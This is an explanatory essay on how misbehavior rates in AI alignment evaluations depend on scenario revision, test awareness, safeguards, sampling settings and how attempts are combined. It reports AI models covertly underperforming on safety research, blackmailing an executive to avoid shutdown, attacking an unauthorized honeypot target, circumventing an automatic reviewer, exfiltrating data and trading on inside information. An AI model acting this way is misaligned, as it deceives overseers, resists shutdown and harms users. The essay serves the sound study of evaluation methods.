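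A hidden checklist measured how much of the work Astra finished. Astra completed about 10% of the items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research, according to the result thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

OpenAI then removed certain runs to see what would close the gap of six percentage points. Removing those in which Astra openly refused narrowed it to 5 points, and also removing those in which the chain of thought stated a decision to withhold help narrowed it to 4.7. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. This links the shortfall to Astra's misgivings about the work but doesn't prove that they caused it, because tasks that raise doubts may differ in other ways too. Another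 wording change points to misgivings. Adding an instruction to be careful, which an evaluator might include to make a model safer, made the covert behavior worse and widened the gap by half.

A single run would not have revealed this, because a model that finishes 10% of a hard task looks like a model that finds the task hard. The problem shows up only when the run is compared with the matched version. That may be why AISI found no instances in its own test of whether Astra sabotages safety research. The gap is also much larger than the rate at which Astra's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help without telling the user. In employees' everyday coding requests, that rate was 0.25% for safety requests and 0.11% for capabilities requests.

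### Revising a scenario until the behavior appears

All of these comparisons publish both wordings. More often a reader sees only one version of a scenario, the one its authors kept.

Researchers studying a rare behavior seldom get it from the first draft of a scenario, so they raise the stakes, close off an escape route, rewrite an email and run it again. This is reasonable, since a scenario in which models never misbehave is of little use for studying why they do. But the resulting rate applies only to the final draft.

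Suppose a team writes ten versions of a scenario. A model misbehaves in 0% of runs in seven of them, and in 5%, 10% and 52% of runs in the other three. The team publishes only the version with the 52% rate. That rate is accurate for that version, and another thousand runs would confirm it, but the average across all ten versions is 6.7%.

Chance can inflate the figure further if the team selects and measures on the same runs. Say it writes 20 versions, all with a true rate of 5%, and tries each one ten times. The probability that a particular version shows two or more cases is

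1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.086

and the probability that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.914²⁰, or about 83%. The team would probably end up with a scenario that seems to produce misbehavior at least 20% of the time when the real figure is 5%. Fresh runs of the chosen version fix this error. They do nothing about the gap between 52% and 6.7%, which a reader can judge only if the report gives the number of discarded versions and what happened in them.

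OpenAI says it "deliberately designed and repeatedly revised" one of its tests for Astra to produce unintended contact between agents. In the test, an agent has a browsing task but no internet connection, and it can reach a simulated message board full of instructions to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the board's instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none. OpenAI doesn't say how many revisions it made or which model it was testing when it made them. The choice of model affects the comparison, because a scenario revised until an older model fails will tend to make later models look better than they are. Still, GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model that OpenAI released after Astra, also failed at times, following the instructions in 11% of samples.

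Tests also change after publication. In September, OpenAI reran several of its alignment tests in slightly updated versions. One measures whether a model tries to get around an automatic reviewer that has just blocked its action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs on the original version and 7.3% on the updated one.

The best-known scenario of this kind comes from Anthropic's June 2025 study of what it calls agentic misalignment. A model handling email at a fictional company learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times per model to see how often each would use the affair to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

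Anthropic reached these rates after revising the prompt several times, and it wrote the story so that blackmail was nearly the model's only way to save itself. Like other rates from hand-built scenarios, the 96% doesn't measure how often an email assistant would blackmail anyone. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of the write-up, including Anthropic's statement that it knew of no such case in real deployments of its own or other companies' models.

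Models from every major developer that Anthropic tested showed some willingness to do harm. Revisions to the scenario are less likely to explain this consistency, because one prompt is unlikely to have been tuned to all of the models. Newer models may well behave differently. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did nothing harmful in METR's scenario with the trapped executive, which closely resembles the most extreme one in Anthropic's study, though METR ran it only ten times.

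### Whether the model takes the scenario for a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it depends largely on how the scenario is set up. For example, a blackmail plot that unfolds within a few emails in a model's inbox is not very lifelike, and models sometimes notice.

Anthropic looked at this in the blackmail study by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. This suggests that the rate depends heavily on how convincing the scenario is. But the runs were grouped by what the model stated, and it may be more likely to call the scenario a test in runs where it is already inclined to behave well.

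Williams and colleagues used three measures of how often GPT-5.2 showed awareness of being tested, both in tests and in ordinary use. One monitor read the chain of thought for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test. Another looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work. For the third measure, they showed a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 the whole conversation and asked whether it was a test or real use.

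| Where GPT-5.2's conversations came from | Voiced awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming | Classified as a test when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming tests | 26.8% | 61.9% | 99.99% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 1.2% | 76.0% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 0% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Simulated deployment | 0.007% | 0.076% | 5.1% |
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 0.018% | 0.12% | 5.4% |

Scheming tests check whether a model will secretly work against the people in charge of it. GPT-5.2 voiced awareness of being tested about 1,500 times as often in these tests as in production. The simulated deployment, which reuses real conversations, was close to production on all three measures, which is one of the better arguments for the method.

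The last column is the most worrying for anyone who writes scenarios by hand, because GPT-5.2 could identify practically every traditional test when asked, including those where it had never mentioned being tested. Its reasoning suggested that it recognized most of them from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not have that in mind while working, so this column probably overstates the problem. The voiced rate probably understates it, because a model can act on something it doesn't write down.

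Whether awareness of being tested changes behavior is less settled than the blackmail figures suggest. In its first analysis of GPT-5, Apollo Research found fewer signs of awareness in deceptive runs, and took this as evidence that the model behaved better when aware of being tested. Apollo later repeated the analysis with improved graders. Awareness and deception still had a slight negative correlation over all 3,110 samples (r = −0.051), but only because the scenarios that were more obviously tests happened to have less deception. Within individual environments there was generally no relationship, and in one the aware runs were more deceptive. Apollo withdrew its earlier conclusion and would now like to vary how obvious a test is, or insert and remove the awareness directly. Either would give much stronger evidence than counting signs of awareness in model outputs.

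Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as finding still more signs of this awareness in Astra's November 2026 successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

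Awareness also appeared in OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, which used real prompts. Astra expressed it in 9.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. To check whether this explained Astra's lower rate of serious flags, OpenAI dropped every task in which either model showed signs of awareness. Astra's advantage rose slightly, from 53% to 57%. The check can't account for awareness that neither model expressed.

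### The honeypot test and the dispute over it

This problem is at the center of an argument about one of OpenAI's most prominent results for Astra. ExploitGym is an academic benchmark of security problems in which a model has to break into an assigned target and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI selected some of the hardest problems and added a honeypot, or planted temptation, by putting a second copy of the flag in a neighboring system that was not an authorized target. Reaching the second copy takes about as much effort as solving one of the benchmark's easier problems. In OpenAI's view, the instructions didn't need to forbid taking it, because a well-aligned model should leave it alone however often its legitimate attempts fail.

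OpenAI wrote the test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident that began with difficult ExploitGym problems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in around half of the runs (55.4% in the system card and 48% in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*). Astra never attacked it and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs, so in nearly all runs it failed without taking the shortcut.

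Critics had two main objections. The first was that Astra may have recognized that it was being tested. The publication Transformer pointed out that this makes it hard to tell a safe model from one that knew it was being graded, and that Astra may recognize tests more often than its written reasoning shows, because it writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors. The second objection was that OpenAI might have trained away the specific behavior that had embarrassed it and left the underlying tendency in place. The drop to zero came in tests modeled on the Hugging Face incident, while improvements elsewhere were smaller.

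OpenAI revised the system card on September 9, six days after publishing it. OpenAI now states that it did not build honeypot training environments to target this test or reproduce the incident. Its training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, and the honeypot was meant to check whether Astra also avoids them in an unfamiliar situation. OpenAI added that a result of zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world, and that this test with two planted services provides limited evidence about other tasks.

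If this account is accurate, it answers the objection that OpenAI trained Astra on the test itself. But a model penalized for every instance of cheating that graders catch could still learn to avoid the kinds they catch, including cheating on honeypots.

OpenAI conceded more than it disputed about awareness. The card likens tests in which a model voices metagaming to contaminated tests, which the model saw during training. OpenAI found significantly more metagaming in the honeypot test than in its coding simulation. Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning also touched on how the honeypot had been built, yet Sol attacked it about half the time. Suspecting a trap therefore doesn't guarantee good behavior, which counts only weakly in Astra's favor because the two models may draw different conclusions from the same suspicion.

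AISI's supply-chain test is the more useful check on the honeypot result. Like the honeypot, it presents a hard security problem after failed attempts, with a forbidden way around it. Astra's rate on this test was 12% under the looser instructions, so its restraint around OpenAI's planted services did not extend to a fairly similar situation written by someone else.

### System prompts and safeguards

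Developers deploy models with a system prompt, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitors that can stop an agent. A test may leave these out, in which case it measures the model alone rather than something closer to the product.

OpenAI measured the effect of one such layer, its confirmation policy, by running its workplace tests with and without it. The policy is a set of instructions for when the agent must stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. Users get it by default. In the tests, the model uses realistic applications for email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales. The tasks are adversarial, with vague instructions and confusingly similar files, but each can be completed safely.

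| Workplace tests | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

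The policy removed more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's misaligned outcomes but only about an eighth of Astra's. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so it may already do much of what the policy requires. Sol's rate is 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. A developer advertising the new model's progress would choose the first ratio, but the second is more useful to a customer deciding whether to upgrade.

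The policy's effect also varied by type of harm. It cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by four fifths, presumably because a purchase is an obvious moment to stop and ask. Data exfiltration, in which information ends up somewhere it shouldn't, fell by less than 40% for Sol and did not fall for Astra, perhaps because an agent that doesn't notice it is about to disclose something has no reason to ask for permission.

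Other tests of Astra ran with fewer safeguards than users have. OpenAI measured deception in coding tasks without the standard instructions its products use to discourage it. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, and noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to stop the behavior it observed. These choices are sensible when the aim is to learn what the model tends to do, since classifiers can fail and some users find ways past them. But the 29.2% is therefore the rate without classifiers. Estimating how many attacks would get through in practice also requires knowing how often the classifiers miss an attack. Multiplying the two rates would still assume that the classifiers miss the model's most determined attempts no more often than the rest.

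## Temperature, reasoning effort and other sampling settings

Even with the same prompts and scenario, a misbehavior rate depends on the settings the model runs under (s in the formula). Older reports usually gave a temperature. Many system cards now give a reasoning effort instead, partly because people outside the company can no longer set the temperature on several of the newest models.

### How temperature changes a rate

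A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and the sampling software converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …]

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, Pᵢ is the probability that the model picks it, and T is the temperature. Dividing by a T below 1 increases the differences between scores, so likely tokens become likelier and unlikely ones rarer. Division by zero is undefined, so at T = 0 the software takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

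Suppose the model has only two options, and at T = 1 it picks the bad one with probability p. At any other temperature the probability is

p(T) = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a 1% option falls to 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.99²), or about 0.01%.

| Temperature | Rare misbehavior | Common misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 69% |
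| 0 | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature hides rare misbehavior and exaggerates misbehavior that is likelier than any alternative, even if its probability is well under half. For example, if the bad option has a 40% chance at T = 1 and two harmless ones have 30% each, the bad option's chance rises to 47% at T = 0.5 and to 100% at T = 0.

Temperature's effect on a reported rate depends on how the misbehavior is spread over the prompts. For example, suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 prompts. The first has a 0.6% chance of misbehaving on every prompt. The second has a 60% chance on ten of the prompts and never misbehaves on the others. At T = 1 both have a rate of 0.6%. At T = 0.5 the first model's rate is 0.004% and the second's is 0.69%, so an evaluator would conclude that the second is about 190 times worse. Converting a rate from one temperature to another therefore requires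 knowing the probabilities for the individual prompts.

The effect of temperature is harder to predict for longer outputs, because the formula applies to each token and a rollout may contain many thousands of them. Early choices also determine which later choices the model faces. For example, suppose that at T = 1 an agent starts with a careful approach in 55% of runs and a shortcut in 45%, and that it cheats in 70% of the shortcut runs and none of the careful ones. It then cheats in about 32% of all runs. At T = 0.5 the rate rises to 34%, because the agent takes the shortcut less often but cheats more reliably when it does. The rate falls to 26% at T = 0.2 and to zero at T = 0, where the agent always starts carefully. If the shortcut had been the 55% option, the agent would cheat in every run at T = 0.

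### An insider-trading scenario at eleven temperatures

Real models show a similar pattern. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reran a scenario from Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024) in which an AI agent can trade illegally on inside information. The study tested seven models at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 300 runs at each step.

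DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6, but its rate fell at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% at temperature 0 to about 30% at 0.7 and above, with more than half of the increase coming before 0.3. Mistral Small 3.2 traded illegally in 59% to 76% of runs, slightly less often as the temperature rose.

The two-option formula fits Mistral, whose common misbehavior became a little more common at low temperatures. It can't produce DeepSeek's curve, because an option the model picks more than half the time at T = 0.6 should be even more common at T = 0. The example of the agent and its shortcut suggests an explanation. At T = 0 DeepSeek nearly always writes the same opening, and that opening may happen to lead to a legal decision.

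Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the trade at any temperature. Libert and colleagues point out that these models may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or may have learned to recognize a well-known published scenario. It's also possible that GPT-5's temperature never changed. According to a table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company's reasoning models generally allow no sampling parameters. In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who requested a temperature of 0.1 from GPT-5 nano got an error. If some software between the researchers and GPT-5 dropped the setting, all 3,300 GPT-5 runs used the same temperature.

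The researchers also repeated the 300-run measurement six times at a fixed temperature, and the results varied by 3 to 10 percentage points. Chance could explain most of this, since with a true rate of 50%, the highest and lowest of six such measurements would typically differ by about 7 points. Surprisingly, the variation was no smaller at low temperatures, even though a model that always takes its highest-scoring token should give the same result every time.

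In this scenario, details of the prompt mattered more than temperature. At a fixed temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.3 70B traded illegally in 0% to 88.7% of runs, depending on details that should be irrelevant, such as the company's name. A report that states the exact temperature but paraphrases the prompt therefore omits the more important information.

### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

Using a single scenario can magnify the effect of temperature, because there are no other prompts to average it with. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four small open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each temperature. A seed is the number that starts the software's random-number generator, so changing it produces a new random draw. A judge model labeled each of the 70,080 responses as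 a refusal, partial help or compliance.

Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 combinations of temperature and seed. The next table shows the share of requests whose label changed between seeds at a fixed temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
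| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Many of these changes are mild. If partial help counts as a refusal, the average share of requests with changing labels, over all temperatures and seeds, drops from 24.9% to 11.4%. The instability was concentrated in requests that models find ambiguous. Of the 112 requests about copyright, 89% were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. The figure was 22% for hacking and zero for self-harm, although only 15 requests concerned self-harm.

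Larsen warns that evaluators using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This can happen with a single request, but it is much less likely with an average over hundreds of requests, because the changes largely cancel. Even if a fifth of the 876 requests were coin flips between refusing and complying, the compliance rate would typically change by less than one percentage point between seeds.

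Outright compliance was least common at T = 1, at 3.0%. Because low temperatures hide rare failures, one might have expected the opposite. Larsen suggests that responses at T = 1 may be less coherent, so some fail to help with the request even when the model doesn't refuse. All four models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, which may stay more coherent at this temperature.

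### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical outputs

Greedy decoding does not sample randomly, yet labels still changed at T = 0. Larsen found that Llama gave exactly the same response with all five seeds for 73.4% of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

The likely cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the last digit. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits long sums into pieces, and how it splits them can depend on how many other requests it is handling. The difference is usually harmless, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token.

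The insider-trading results show the same thing. At T = 0, DeepSeek traded illegally in 16 of 300 runs (5.3%), whereas a fully deterministic model given the same prompt 300 times would have done so in every run or in none.

The judge also adds variation, which setting the tested model's temperature to 0 does not control. Larsen looked at the requests for which all five responses at T = 0 were identical, so any change of label had to come from the judge. The label changed for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama and for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had run at its default temperature of 1.

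Researchers who run a model on their own machines can force the software to add numbers in a fixed order, though this usually slows it down. Those who use a model through a company's servers normally can't, so they have to treat even a T = 0 result as one of several possible samples.

### Which models let outsiders set the temperature

For most of the leading commercial models, outsiders can no longer repeat an experiment like the insider-trading one. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests must leave out temperature and top-p (a related setting) unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so outsiders can't set their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but a temperature study would measure them with their reasoning turned off, which is not how OpenAI runs its alignment tests.

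Anthropic has made a similar change. Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts a temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, and neither does Claude Fable 5, according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*. OpenRouter and LiteLLM sell software that passes requests to many models. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both Claude models and has probably kept the restriction. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, and Google describes the sampling settings as deprecated for its newer Flash models. Anyone who downloads and runs an open-weight model can still set its temperature.

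The companies also differ in how they handle a request that includes a forbidden setting. Some return an error, which is inconvenient but shows that the setting was rejected. When someone sends a temperature to Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter, the request succeeds but the setting has no effect. A researcher could request five temperatures this way, get nearly equal rates and report that the model's behavior doesn't depend on temperature.

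### Reasoning effort

Without temperature, reasoning effort is the main setting outsiders can change. GPT-6.1 Sol has five effort levels: "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max".

A temperature of 0.7 specifies the same calculation for every model, but each developer decides what its effort levels mean. Anthropic's current models use "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides when and how much to reason, and the effort level only influences that decision. The same effort level can also produce different amounts of reasoning in different versions of a model. In its card for Astra, OpenAI compares versions from different points in training at the same requested effort, and notes that the length of the reasoning may have changed between them.

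Testing models at their default reasoning effort can make a comparison unfair, because the defaults differ. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists "high" as the default for Claude Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, and "medium" for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so an evaluator who tests all four at their defaults is comparing models at two different levels. Requesting the same level for each model can also fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has no "xhigh" level, so OpenRouter runs an "xhigh" request at "high" without notice.

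Less evidence has been published on how reasoning effort affects misbehavior than on how temperature does, and the results are mixed. More reasoning gives a model more time to notice that an action is off limits, but also to find a way around an obstacle or work out that it is being tested. In Apollo Research's tests, for example, Astra's rate of voiced test awareness rose from 41.1% at "xhigh" effort to 50.6% at "max". This makes low misbehavior rates harder to interpret at the highest setting, which OpenAI uses for most of its headline alignment figures.

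Reasoning effort can also change the gap between two models. OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was especially large at very low reasoning settings. A developer who reports only one effort level could make the progress look larger or smaller by choosing which one.

Some products now have a second control of this kind. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, run on Astra with a time budget that guides how long they work. OpenAI repeated several alignment tests with simulated budgets from 4 minutes to one year. One test measures how often the agent tries to get around a warning that prohibits an action. Astra did so in 15.0% to 17.2% of runs with time budgets, compared with 17.4% at maximum reasoning effort and no time budget. The budget made proportionally more difference in a test where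 the search tool was unavailable. Astra failed to admit this in 1.6% of runs at maximum effort and in 2.5% to 3.3% with time budgets.

### Two figures for one honeypot test

The system card and the launch page for Astra give different rates for how often GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot. The card reports 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. The launch page reports 48% in its text and 48.2% in its results table.

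The two documents don't show whether effort, the obvious explanation, accounts for the discrepancy. A note below the tables on OpenAI's launch page describes the scores as "the maximum at any effort". If this means the highest rate, 48.2% can't be correct, because the card reports a higher rate at an effort level that the note covers. If it means the best score, which on this test is the lowest rate, 48.2% could come from a lower effort level. The launch page doesn't specify which it means.

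OpenAI may instead have counted different outcomes for the two figures. The card's figure covers runs in which Sol "mounted a substantial attack", whether or not it worked, while the launch page refers to going beyond the authorized target. When OpenAI reran a slightly updated version of the test in September, it published attempts and successes separately. Sol attempted the attack in 59.6% of runs and succeeded in 53.0%, a gap of 6.6 points. The card's 55.4% and the launch page's 48.2% are a similar 7.2 points apart, so the launch page figure may include only successes.

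Another row of the same table supports this reading. It lists a rate of 0.29% for Sol on a "circumvention benchmark". According to the card, Sol tried to get around the automatic reviewer in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup in only 0.3%. If this is the same test, the launch page used the stricter count there too.

The figures in the two documents may also come from different versions of Sol. OpenAI cautions in the card that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. The different count seems the most likely of the three explanations, though neither document confirms it. Astra's rate is 0% in both documents, so the uncertainty affects only the rate for Sol, the older model.

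### Other settings that have to match

Top-p limits which tokens the model can pick. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. This can remove rare behavior completely. Suppose a harmless token has a probability of 99.2% and a harmful one 0.8%. With top-p at 0.999, the model can pick either. With top-p at 0.99, the harmless token reaches the threshold by itself, so the model never picks the harmful one.

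According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, the company changed its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models in 2025 to improve answers and reduce tool errors. Anyone who measured a Claude model before and after that change without setting top-p used two different values, and their own code would not show it. Libert and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing top-p at 1, which keeps every token, and so did Larsen.

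Limits on response length can hide misbehavior that would have come later. Larsen stopped every response at 512 tokens, enough to show whether a model refuses but perhaps not whether a long answer becomes harmful near the end. For agents, the limit is often a number of turns. OpenAI found that a 300-turn limit had cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a test of hacking skill to 5.5%, compared with 11.5% at similar settings when the model hit fewer limits. That test measured ability, but an agent that runs out of turns before it can finish an attack will also look better behaved than it is. Longer sessions give a model more opportunities to misbehave. When OpenAI gave dots ten tasks instead of five between the first task and the last, the share of samples with a moderate overstep rose from 8.6% to 19.7%.

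A model's name may not identify the exact version tested. AI companies release dated snapshots, which stay fixed, and shorter names, which they can redirect to another model. For example, a request for "gpt-5.6" goes to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's guide to that series. The version of Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations also differs slightly from the one available to developers. Companies can also retire snapshots. OpenAI plans to shut down the November 2025 snapshot of GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027, after which no outsider will be able to rerun a test on it.

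Developers can have another model answer requests that Claude Fable 5.1's safety classifiers decline, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. OpenAI used this option when it ran a health benchmark on Fable 5.1, with Claude Opus 5 answering the declined requests. In a misbehavior test, the declined requests would often be the most dangerous ones, so the rate reported for one model could partly reflect another model's behavior.

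Agents' behavior also depends on the software around them, which supplies their tools, passes messages and controls what they see. To compare Astra with other companies' models on computer tasks, OpenAI used a simple generic setup instead of Codex, and warned that Codex can produce different error rates. On the launch page, GPT-5.6 Sol had a misaligned outcome in 22.0% of tasks and Astra in 2.4%, a ratio of about nine. In the system card's workplace tests without the confirmation policy, which appear to be of the same kind, the ratio was 5.5. The task selection may also differ, so the software may not explain all of the difference between the two ratios.

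Changing the software often changes the instructions too. In the test with the simulated message board, Astra communicated with the other agents in 27% of the samples in which it found the board. When OpenAI repeated the test with the software for dots, Astra never did. But that software's instructions include a confirmation policy that restricts contact with outside agents unless the user asks for it. The policy may explain the drop, and an evaluator who reported only "GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort" would have omitted this possible cause.

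## Repeated attempts and how they are combined

An evaluator also has to decide how many times to try each prompt. An attempt is one trial, in which the model produces one output (a response or a rollout) and the judge labels it. Most evaluators repeat the same prompt with fresh random sampling. Some reword the prompt or change the settings each time and count each variant as an attempt.

There are four common ways to combine the results:

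- The average is the number of flagged attempts divided by the number of all attempts. It estimates the rate R in the general formula.
- The at-least-once rate is the share of prompts for which the judge flags one or more of k attempts. Researchers also call it ASR@k (for attack success rate), best-of-k or Top-1.
- The worst case is the most serious result in a set. If the judge only answers yes or no, taking the worst of each prompt's attempts gives the at-least-once rate. Some researchers instead look for the prompt with the highest rate.
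- The majority result gives each prompt the label that most of its attempts received.

Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts five times each. The judge flags one prompt four times, two prompts once each and the other seven never. The same 50 labels give four different rates, depending on how the evaluator combines the attempts.

| Way of combining | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 of 50 attempts | 12% |
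| At least once | 3 of 10 prompts | 30% |
| Majority | 1 of 10 prompts | 10% |
| Highest rate for one prompt | 4 of 5 attempts | 80% |

The majority result is a poor measure of rare misbehavior because it discards anything that happens in less than half of the attempts. If a prompt has a 10% chance of producing misbehavior on each attempt, a majority of five attempts will show it less than 1% of the time. In Larsen's study of refusals, one request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. Reporting only the most common result, a partial answer, would leave out the 8 full answers.

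Larsen uses the combined result mainly to check how far an evaluator can trust a single response. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the combined result 92.5% of the time across all temperatures, and 90.3% at temperature 1. One attempt is therefore usually enough to show how this model normally responds to a request, but not to detect behavior that occurs only occasionally.

### From one attempt to many

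If a prompt has probability p of producing misbehavior on each attempt, the model behaves well once with probability 1 − p, and k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same, so it probably underestimates the risk from someone who uses each refusal to improve the next request.

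If every prompt has a 0.2% chance of producing misbehavior on each attempt, the at-least-once rate is about 2% for 10 attempts and 18% for 100. A published average can be converted this way only if all the prompts have the same probability. If 2% of the prompts produce misbehavior 10% of the time and the rest never do, the average is still 0.2%. But after 10 attempts, about 65% of the risky prompts, or 1.3% of all prompts, have produced misbehavior at least once. After 100 attempts, practically all of the risky prompts have, so the at-least-once rate is about 2% and can't go higher.

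| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt fails 0.2% of the time | 2% of prompts fail 10% of the time | 0.2% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 18% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper about models that can retry a problem until they solve it, gives the general formula for a set of prompts:

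at-least-once rate = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)^k

The first and last columns of rates in the table are the limits for any set of prompts with the same average, so an average of 0.2% means a 100-attempt rate between 0.2% and 18%. The more unevenly failures are spread across the prompts, the lower the 100-attempt rate is, because more of the failures fall on prompts that have already failed.

Real prompts differ in this way. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined repeated attempts by several leading models on 159 harmful prompts. For a single prompt, the chance of seeing no failure shrank exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across all prompts usually shrank much more slowly, because some prompts were very unlikely to produce a failure on any one attempt. Llama 3 8B had too few such prompts to show this slower decline.

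Evaluators who make several attempts per prompt should therefore publish the counts for each prompt. They don't have to release the prompts themselves. A short table of how many prompts had no flags, one flag, two flags and so on is enough. If a prompt had c flags in n attempts, a reader can estimate its at-least-once rate for any smaller number of attempts k:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For a prompt with two flagged attempts out of 20, 45% of the possible groups of five attempts contain at least one flag. Averaging this percentage over all the prompts gives the rate for the whole set.

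Judging errors accumulate in the same way as failures. If a judge wrongly flags one innocent response in 1,000, a model that never misbehaves will still have an at-least-once rate of about 9.5% over 100 attempts.

### Attack success rates that measure different things

An attack success rate is a misbehavior rate for prompts meant to make a model break its rules. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of these rates are unsound. In their view, each rate estimates an underlying probability that is defined partly by how attempts are combined. They liken comparing rates that combine attempts differently to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Adding patients would make both survival estimates more precise, but it wouldn't make them comparable.

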